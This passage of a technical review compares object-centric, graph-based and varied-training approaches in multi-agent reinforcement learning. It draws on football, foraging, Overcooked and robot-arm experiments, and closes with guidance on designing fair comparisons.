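They tested this in football and in three particle-environment tasks rendered as images, where simple colour thresholds were enough to find the objects. The table gives average rewards (higher is better) for some of the particle tasks.

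| Input and network | Navigation, 3 agents | Predator–prey, 6 predators | Pushing a ball, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image, convolutional network | −654.7 | −107.2 | −349.5 |
| Image with every pixel labelled by type, convolutional network | −653.1 | −96.6 | −352.9 |
| Tracked objects, flat network | −392.0 | 46.8 | −345.4 |
| Tracked objects, graph network | −381.1 | 279.4 | −217.6 |

Perfect pixel labels hardly helped, so knowing what each part of the image shows was not enough. In navigation, nearly all the gain came from replacing the image with a list of objects. In the pushing task, the list made almost no difference until a graph network processed it. The last two rows use the same objects, so they compare flat and relational processing with several agents fairly directly.

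In full football matches, a team with five controlled players that used tracked objects won by an average of 1.67 goals, while a convolutional network lost by an average of 0.75. Results varied by 1.8 goals, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The difference was much clearer in a drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, where the average scores were 0.98 and 0.05. But the convolutional network had no access to the labelled images, and no flat network received the tracked objects in football. Liu and colleagues also trained each team at the size they tested, so they did not test generalisation to new team sizes.

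*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to guide agents' attention. In level-based foraging, two agents receive images of a 12×12 grid with eight apples, and must work together to collect each apple. Each agent's attention forms a map over the image, and its partner receives this map one step later. During training, a detector marks the apples, and an extra loss pulls each agent's attention towards the apples its partner will attend to next. When agents from separate training runs played together, this method scored higher than the methods it was compared with in foraging, a card game and Overcooked.

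The agents need no detector after training, although they still need access to each other's attention maps. MARC's critic likewise needs a list of entities only during training, so a designer could take that list from the simulator and give the actors raw images.

Other multi-agent work with images has different aims. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) fuses the whole team's sensory input into one shared world model. In *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication* (2023), agents learn to tell each other how the objects in an image are arranged.

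### Learned objects and single robot arms

*Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) compares three image encoders on a simulated robot arm. SAVi is a version of slot attention for video, while R3M and DINO are larger pretrained models without object slots. The policies learned by imitating 2,000 expert demonstrations per task, while the encoders stayed fixed. The table gives success rates for SAVi and R3M but omits DINO, which failed every time.

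| Change after training | Push a cube: SAVi | Push a cube: R3M | Pick up a cube: SAVi | Pick up a cube: R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 88% | 56% | 0% |
| New colours of distractor objects | 55% | 26% | 44% | 0% |
| New background colours | 60% | 70% | 48% | 0% |
| New sizes of distractor objects | 56% | 76% | 51% | 0% |

The slot-based encoder, SAVi, had its largest advantage when distractors had new colours. Chapin and colleagues write that it also lost less performance than the other encoders in the other pushing tests, but with new sizes SAVi lost 13 percentage points and R3M lost 12. Unlike the other encoders, SAVi had also trained on images from these tasks. Without an encoder that had the same training but no slots, we cannot tell how much the slots contributed.

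Every policy failed at a third task, placing the cube in a bin. The SAVi policy carried the cube to the right place but did not let go. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the single camera's view made the cube look as if it was already inside.

Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, measured the performance lost to perception more directly. In their experiments, a simulated arm learns from recorded behaviour to move cubes to target positions. They ran the same methods with clean object states and with objects extracted from images by deep latent particles, another method that needs no labels.

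With three cubes, two agents without entity structure succeeded in 34% and 48% of trials when given clean states, but in none when given images. An entity-based version of the weaker agent reached 51.5% from clean states and 25% from images. The full method, which also proposes subgoals such as moving one cube first, reached 82.5% and 64.3%. Entity structure therefore seems to matter more when the input is an image, although the unstructured agents also used a different image encoder.

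The next table shows how the full method, trained only with three cubes, performed with other numbers and no further training.

| Cubes | Success from clean states | Success from images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 (training) | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 49.0% | 19.3% |
| 6 | 25.7% | 9.5% |

With one cube, using images instead of clean states lowered the success rate only slightly, but with six it cut the rate by about two-thirds. Success also fell with more cubes when the agent used clean states. If each cube carried the same independent risk of failure, an agent that succeeds 82.5% of the time with three cubes should succeed 0.825² = 68% of the time with six. The agent succeeded only 25.7% of the time with six cubes from clean states, so even a perfect detector would leave most of the decline.

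### World models made of objects

Two papers from November 2025 add a model of how the objects will move and interact. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents FIOC-WM, which applies slot attention to the features of a pretrained vision model. It splits each object into a constant part cᵢ, such as colour or mass, and a changing part dᵢ, such as position. Leaving out noise, the model predicts

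dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

where a is the agent's action and the sum covers only the objects that currently interact with i. The model learns this graph, which can change at every step, whereas NRI assigns each pair one fixed type of edge. A high-level policy then picks an interaction to bring about, such as arm with kettle, and a low-level policy carries it out.

In a simple world of moving shapes, FIOC-WM's graphs differed from the true graphs by fewer edges than graphs read off from attention weights did. The effect on control was measured separately, in Libero, a household robotics benchmark.

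| Version | Success on the training task | Success with new combinations of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Full FIOC-WM | 81% | 70% |
| Constant and changing parts not separated | 77% | 64% |
| Every pair of objects linked at every step | 63% | 52% |
| No high-level policy | 58% | 42% |

Learned edges added 18 percentage points over linking every pair in both columns, so the agent lost 11 points on new combinations with or without them. Modelling interactions therefore improved the policy but did not reduce its drop in performance when the objects changed. The comparison may also overstate the benefit for prediction, because the high-level policy chooses its goals from the same graph.

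*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) trains the slots and the world model together, without a pretrained vision model. Its agent, STICA, practises in episodes generated by the world model. On eight first-person navigation and button-pressing tasks, STICA averaged 12.4 points, against 10.2 for DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent without object slots. On a separate task that required pushing one object to a goal, STICA succeeded 33% of the time and DreamerV3 16%. DreamerV3 scored higher on one of the simpler navigation tasks, 19.1 to 13.6.

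In STICA, dividing the scene into objects helped mainly when the policy could use the division. Using slots only in the world model improved performance marginally over a similar model without them. Performance rose noticeably when the policy and value networks also processed the slots separately, and substantially when these networks learned how relevant each slot was to the decision. The paper uses "causal" for this weighting, but explains that the word refers to dependence between vectors, not causal inference.

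Both models have a single learning agent. In a team, some objects would be teammates whose policies change during training, so an interaction function fitted to their old behaviour would become outdated.

### Choosing the edges

Even a perfect list of entities leaves open which pairs to link. The options differ in what the designer has to know in advance.

| Source of edges | Example | What the designer supplies | Likely weakness |
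|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | MARC | The relations that matter | Misses anything the rules leave out, such as distance |
| Distance limit or nearest neighbours | InforMARL, Liu and colleagues | How far influence reaches | Drops a distant teammate heading for the same fruit |
| All pairs, weighted by attention | ORBiT | Nothing about individual pairs | Needs experience to learn which pairs matter |
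| Learned graph | FIOC-WM | A method for learning edges | May pick up coincidences in the training data |

Noisy positions affect these options differently. Suppose a detector places a fruit one cell too far to the right. An agent five cells to the fruit's left is still labelled "left of" it, but an agent directly to its left is no longer labelled "adjacent", the relation that loading depends on. In a graph of the three nearest objects, a single false detection nearby can push out a real neighbour.

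There is some multi-agent evidence on learned relations, though not from images. *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses attention to compute how much weight each agent gives to every other. A randomly drawn code changes these weights, so agents practise the same game under several sets of relations, including some that are not ideal for it. For example, a Pac-Man in a game full of ghosts should watch the ghosts, but if the code makes it also watch rival Pac-Men, it can learn to head for food that no rival is near. This skill becomes useful when there are few ghosts. A further objective favours weights that lead to different actions and differ between games.

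Agents trained this way in several team sizes did better than agents trained in only one. The Pac-Men's normalised score was 1.00 instead of 0.82 against the same ghosts, and 0.85 instead of 0.59 against stronger ones. Training on several sizes does not explain the whole gain, because Reptile, a method that learned one policy from the same range of sizes, did worse. In a treasure-collecting game, agents trained in groups of 3 to 24 also adapted to a group of 48, but only with further training. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough codes, each new game will have a stored strategy that suits it, but acknowledge that the number needed is impractically large. Unlike the FIOC-WM experiments, which made a similar check for objects, they did not check whether the learned weights matched the agents' real influence on each other.

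### Which errors would break coordination?

In a game like foraging, merging agents or failing to see a teammate would probably do the most damage, and briefly missing a fruit the least. This ranking follows from the rules of the game. Of these errors, only missing an object has been tested directly in a multi-agent setting.

Liu and colleagues randomly removed the type and position of objects in three of their particle tasks. Rewards barely fell with 10% missing, and fell by 7% to 15% with 40% missing. Their tracker normally fills a gap with the object's last known position, and the network takes four frames as input at once. If each frame independently loses an object with probability 0.4, the object is missing from all four only 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time. Random gaps are therefore a mild test, because real detectors tend to miss the same object repeatedly, for instance when something covers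 it.

A longer gap matters most when only some teammates miss the object. If both level-2 agents overlook the same fruit, they go to another one together and lose little, but if only one overlooks it, they may wait at different fruits and collect neither. If each agent has its own camera, and each camera independently misses a fruit 10% of the time, exactly one agent misses it in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. Liu and colleagues' agents avoid this problem because they all work from the same image.

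Merging two objects or counting one twice can make an agent misjudge whether a joint action is possible. Suppose agent 2 (level 2) and agent 3 (level 1) are waiting at a level-4 fruit, and agent 1 (level 1) could complete the group. If agent 1's detector merges the other two into a single level-2 agent, the total appears to be 2 + 1 = 3. Agent 1 then has no reason to join, and the others keep waiting. If the detector instead counts agent 2 twice, agents 1 and 2 alone appear to be enough. Haramati and colleagues found duplicates of this kind in their generated subgoals, which occasionally contained the same object at both its current and its target position.

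Objects are most easily merged when they touch, as they do when agents load a fruit together. Having too few slots can also cause mergers. Eight slots cannot hold nine entities separately, so adding a fifth agent to the foraging scene would force the encoder to merge or omit entities unless K were increased. The image encoder can therefore bring back the limit on team size that entity-based policies remove.

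An identity swap happens when the tracker attaches one object's history to another. Suppose two players of the same type stand at positions 0 and 1 and trade places between frames. The correct match has a total squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 and the wrong one has a total of 0, so a tracker that minimises distance picks the wrong match and records no movement. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* lists several ways to keep each slot on the same object, such as using motion and depth cues or training each slot to match its counterpart in other frames.

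A swap does not affect a policy that ignores order and uses only the current frame. It would make GPL perform worse, because GPL stores information about how each teammate behaves. In the earlier example, loading with a partner was worth 0.8 if the partner was reliable and 0.3 if not, and walking to another fruit was worth 0.5. After a swap, the learner would wait for the unreliable partner, losing 0.2, and walk away from the reliable one, losing 0.3.

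Even a perfect detector can't locate a teammate that is out of sight. Remembering the last known position works for a fruit, which doesn't move, but a teammate may have left to help elsewhere. *PC3D* and GPL try to infer such hidden information from past observations. This information can change an agent's decision. In an example from *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with two equally distant objects in view went to the left one. When it also received the positions of seven objects outside its view, its attention to a competitor on the right roughly doubled, and it went right instead.

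## Could varied training or larger networks do the same without built-in structure?

Every way of obtaining entities and relations can introduce errors, so agents might do better without this built-in structure. If training varies the order of entities and the position of the scene enough, a flexible network can in principle learn that neither matters. Simulated experience is also quick to generate. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Overcooked that runs up to 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor. At that speed, 3 billion steps take five hours.

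Hand-built structure has drawbacks too. Comparing every pair of entities takes computation, and MARC's graph omits distance. Fully symmetric networks did badly when one quarter of the arena carried a hidden penalty. Designers can build in only the regularities they think of, while varied training can also teach agents habits that nobody specified, such as getting out of a partner's way. In Vester's game of keys and doors, better training levels alone closed most of the gap between a convolutional network and a graph network with game-specific relations.

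### Many kitchens, five floor plans

Jha and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one policy to play both cooks in a kitchen that changes from episode to episode. The usual alternative is to vary the partners in a single kitchen.

A grid game shows why changing the environment might help agents play with new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides and earn a reward while they stand on different green cells. On a fixed layout, one pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another pair the reverse, so red from one pair and blue from the other choose the same cell. If the starting and goal cells change every episode, "red goes up" no longer works, and agents have to respond to the goals and to each other. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, where perfect play scores 0.955.

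They did much worse, scoring 0.404, when a second pair of goals in another colour meant that partners also had to agree on a colour. Agents trained on that same layout with a population of partners scored 0.251.

The Overcooked generator takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places pots, plates, onions and serving points at random, and may rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees. This gives up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Even if each of the 3 billion training steps used a new kitchen, the agents would see fewer than one in 38 million of them, so they cannot memorise them all.

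Each agent receives a 9×9 grid with 26 layers of features. The network processes it with two small convolutional layers, two dense layers and an LSTM, a recurrent network that remembers earlier steps. In the small game, agents without this memory never earned a positive reward. The network has no entity vectors or relations, but it still has some built-in structure. The input separates types of object into layers, the convolutions reuse their weights across the grid, and both cooks share a policy. However, the first dense layer has separate weights for each place on the grid, so an agent may act differently when a kitchen shifts by one cell.

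Over six training runs, CEC agents scored an average of 130.5 with partners from other runs on the five standard layouts, which were excluded from their training. They beat agents trained on those layouts. FCP and E3T, two methods that train on a single layout and are designed for new partners, scored zero on 100 other generated kitchens. In a study with 80 people on two of the standard layouts, CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T. Participants still rated CEC as the better partner, and it collided with them least.

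Varied training can therefore achieve a lot without entity vectors. But Jha and colleagues did not train an entity-based agent on the same kitchens, so their results do not show whether entity vectors would have helped further.

### Kitchens with unfamiliar walls

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder test. Its generators place the walls as well as the objects, and never start from the floor plans of the test kitchens. The agents again see 26 layers of features and use convolutions and memory. The best network replaces one dense layer with a "mixture of experts", which divides the grid's cells among four small networks.

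The table gives average rewards over five training runs when copies of the same policy play together. Each delivered soup earns a reward of 20. The last column covers 32 additional kitchens, most of them mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a simple one.

| Source of training kitchens | Standard layouts, convolutional network | Standard layouts, mixture of experts | Transformed layouts, mixture of experts |
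|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 2.8 | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Random, with replay of useful kitchens (PLR) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Edits of earlier kitchens (ACCEL) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Generator that learns what challenges the agents (PAIRED) | 0.5 | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The five standard layouts themselves | 204.4 | 216.8 | not reported |

The best agents delivered less than one soup per episode on the standard layouts. The same network delivered almost 11 after training on those layouts directly, so it was large enough to play well. Scores also varied widely between mirrored and rotated kitchens that called for the same strategy, so the agents had not learned to ignore mirroring and rotation.

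The choice of network still mattered. With PAIRED's kitchens, the mixture of experts raised the average from 0.5 to 13.1. It also had 60% more parameters (316,102 against 197,254), so its structure may not explain the whole gain.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues then retrained the CEC agents and tested them on the 32 transformed kitchens, where they earned an average reward of 0.46, or about one soup every 43 episodes. They describe this analysis as preliminary, but it fits how CEC's generator works. The 10¹⁷ possible kitchens differ in their arrangements of objects and starting positions, but their walls come from only five floor plans, which the standard test layouts share. CEC had therefore shown that agents could handle new arrangements on familiar floor plans.

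The challenge does not prove that varied training must fail, either. About a quarter of its randomly generated kitchens were unsolvable. Its agents trained for about 400 million steps, less than a seventh as many as CEC's, and their acting networks were much smaller than CEC's, which has at least 2 million weights based on the listed layer sizes.

The choice of training kitchens also matters. PLR, ACCEL and PAIRED favour kitchens with high estimated regret, the gap between the agents' return and a higher achievable return. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 kitchens and found that selecting them by return worked better than selecting them by regret. It tested agents with a simulated human partner on five unseen layouts, over three training runs.

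Schäfer's preliminary warehouse experiments tested how varied training and the choice of observation affect generalisation. He trained robots with shelf blocks either of height 8 only or of heights from 3 to 10, then tested them on heights from 2 to 15. Robots that received absolute coordinates and trained on one height could not generalise at all. Replacing the coordinates with a 5×5 local view helped considerably even without varied training, and varied training helped with either input. Adding convolutions did not clearly improve generalisation, but it let robots learn from a larger 11×11 view. Changing the input therefore gave some of the benefit of varied training without using a graph.

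### Shuffling the data or fixing the network

Data augmentation creates variety from experience the agents already have. *Experience Augmentation* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version for teams that swaps similar agents in stored transitions, so agent 1's experience can also train agent 2. The observations, actions and rewards must change together. For example, if two enemies swap slots in a StarCraft observation, "attack enemy 1" must become "attack enemy 2".

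For a value network Q, training then minimises the average over shuffles g of

(Q(g·o, g·a) − y)²

where o is the observation, a is the action and y is the target value. An invariant network instead satisfies Q(g·o, g·a) = Q(o, a) for every shuffle, even before training.

Suppose a flat network learns to add two agents' levels by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One training example has levels 1 and 3 and a total of 4. The network could fit it with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0, but would output 12 if the agents swapped slots. Adding the swapped example leaves only one solution, w₁ = w₂ = 1. If there is a spare third slot, its weight remains arbitrary until shuffled examples place agents there, after which w₃ must be 1. A network with a single shared weight learns the correct value, 1, from the first example, and that weight works for every slot.

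Augmentation can therefore teach an exact invariance in a simple case, and can also train the weights on spare slots. Larger nonlinear networks usually learn the invariance only approximately, and may lose it in scenes unlike those in training. The network with built-in invariance keeps it in every scene, but it can still choose a bad action, as SEGNN's failure with six agents showed.

A designer can also make a flat network exactly invariant by averaging its output over all orders. In the foraging scene, this takes 144 passes through the network, and adding a fifth agent raises that to 4! × 4! = 576.

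*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) tested how much guaranteeing exact equivariance helps agents coordinate with new partners. One set of agents trained on randomly permuted versions of a game, a method called Other-Play. A second set trained in a similar way, but their policies were then made exactly equivariant to 5 or 10 permutations, and they coordinated better. Because both sets trained with random permutations, the experiment shows the benefit of adding a guarantee to varied training and does not compare the two as alternatives.

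*Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) reports that in earlier work, models trained with augmentation alone often generalised worse and needed more data, larger networks and longer training. Hao and colleagues add that the extra examples take more computation and contain no new information. But they warn that the shared encoders in many invariant networks limit what those networks can represent.

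Augmentation has an advantage over built-in structure when a symmetry holds in only part of the task. In foraging, for example, shift symmetry fails near the borders. *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) encourages symmetry through augmentation and an extra training objective, so that the network can still break the symmetry where the task requires it.

Baselines that share one policy across agents already get part of the benefit of shuffling, because each agent's experience trains the policy they all use. *ESP* (2023) describes shuffling similar agents as another way of looking at parameter sharing. The shared policy may still respond to the order in which it receives the entities, so parameter sharing does not replace input shuffling.

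Augmentation can also cover changes that no symmetry describes. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) expands training to include states that unfamiliar partners might bring about, and independently trained agents then coordinate successfully. Some failures with new partners therefore occur because agents reach states they did not encounter in training, and making the network order-invariant would not prevent this.

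### Entity inputs in large game-playing systems

Three well-known systems from 2019 combined large-scale training with entity inputs. In one of them, hide-and-seek, OpenAI describes the agents' representation as independent of the order of objects and other agents. The network had 1.6 million parameters. Baker and colleagues found that training failed with much smaller batches of experience, and that agents reached fewer of the six stages of strategy when the environment was less randomised. These experiments varied scale and variety but kept the entity structure, so they do not show what the structure contributed.

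OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between teams of five. It encoded units with shared layers and pooled the results, but most of its roughly 159 million parameters were in a large LSTM. Its scaling experiments varied batch size, the age of the training data and how often the network reused that data, but did not compare the shared unit encoding with a flat input.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, applied a transformer to a list of units and used a separate convolutional network for the map. It could select units from the list as targets, much as UPDeT later did. One network commanded a whole army, so AlphaStar was not a team of agents with separate observations. Its ablations measured playing strength in the same game, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform with new numbers or types of unit. Mahajan and colleagues argue more broadly that AlphaStar,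 OpenAI Five and similar work achieved impressive results but give little insight into when to expect generalisation, or how much.

There is more direct evidence that larger networks can replace built-in structure, but it comes from single-agent experiments. In the StarCraft II mini-games, agents with attention coped better with new numbers of marines, but this advantage shrank in larger networks. In Seaquest, using a much larger convolutional network eliminated a graph network's advantage.

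### What a fair comparison would match

To measure what entities and relations add, an experiment has to keep several other things equal.

| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Information | An edge such as "can open" gives away part of the solution, while a graph without distances withholds some of the input |
| Coordinate frame | Relative coordinates alone can double a score, as they did for a transformer in Atari |
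| Parameters | The total can match while one network spends most of its weights on fixed places in the grid |
| Tuning | Settings chosen for one architecture or one layout may put others at a disadvantage |
| Training variety | A graph trained on many layouts may beat a flat network trained on one because of the layouts |
| Number of runs | Chance differences between runs can hide a real effect or look like one |

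The convolutional actor in the Overcooked challenge has 197,254 parameters. The layer sizes imply that 110,656 of them, or 56%, are in the first dense layer, which has separate weights for each of the 54 cells. A network that pooled the cells could use those parameters elsewhere. Tuning is also difficult because full runs take too much compute, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues chose their settings in small single-layout runs.

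Comparisons should also account for differences in test settings. To make the difficulty rise with team size, *SPECTra* switched off an action-masking option in SMACv2 and let agents see every enemy within range. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those from the standard benchmark.

Most of these experiments have too few runs to detect moderate effects. If two methods differ by one standard deviation of their run-to-run variation, an experiment needs about 17 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. With five runs of each, the difference has to be about two standard deviations for the same chance of detection. A null result from five runs therefore rules out only large effects.

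Three studies from 2025 and 2026 match several of these conditions. Akman and Kucharski gave every method the same kind of actor input and the same training team sizes. In larger Spread teams, a critic that treated the agents as a set barely beat a flat critic with padded input. The set critic did clearly better in the warehouse, but that may only reflect the problems of padding. Wang and colleagues gave a flat network the same local coordinates as LEGO. In that comparison, LEGO's graph encoders improved the policy but did not make it noticeably more robust to new starting positions.

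Derstroff and colleagues varied the coordinate frame and the network separately. With relative coordinates, the transformer did little better than the dense network on modified games. Shuffling the object list hurt only the dense network, but that network had not trained on shuffled lists, so the test does not show whether such training would have made it as robust to shuffling as the transformer.

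None of these studies combined a matched comparison with layouts as varied as those in CEC. Overcooked would suit such an experiment. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest graph or object-centric inputs as future work, although mainly to remove the fixed grid size. Researchers could train flat, convolutional, entity-based and relational agents on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 kitchens, give them all the same information and relative coordinates, and test them on new floor plans. If the relational agents' advantage shrank as the number of kitchens grew, their built-in structure would mainly be reducing the amount of training experience they need. If the advantage persisted, the structure would be providing something that the other networks do not learn from more kitchens of the same kind.
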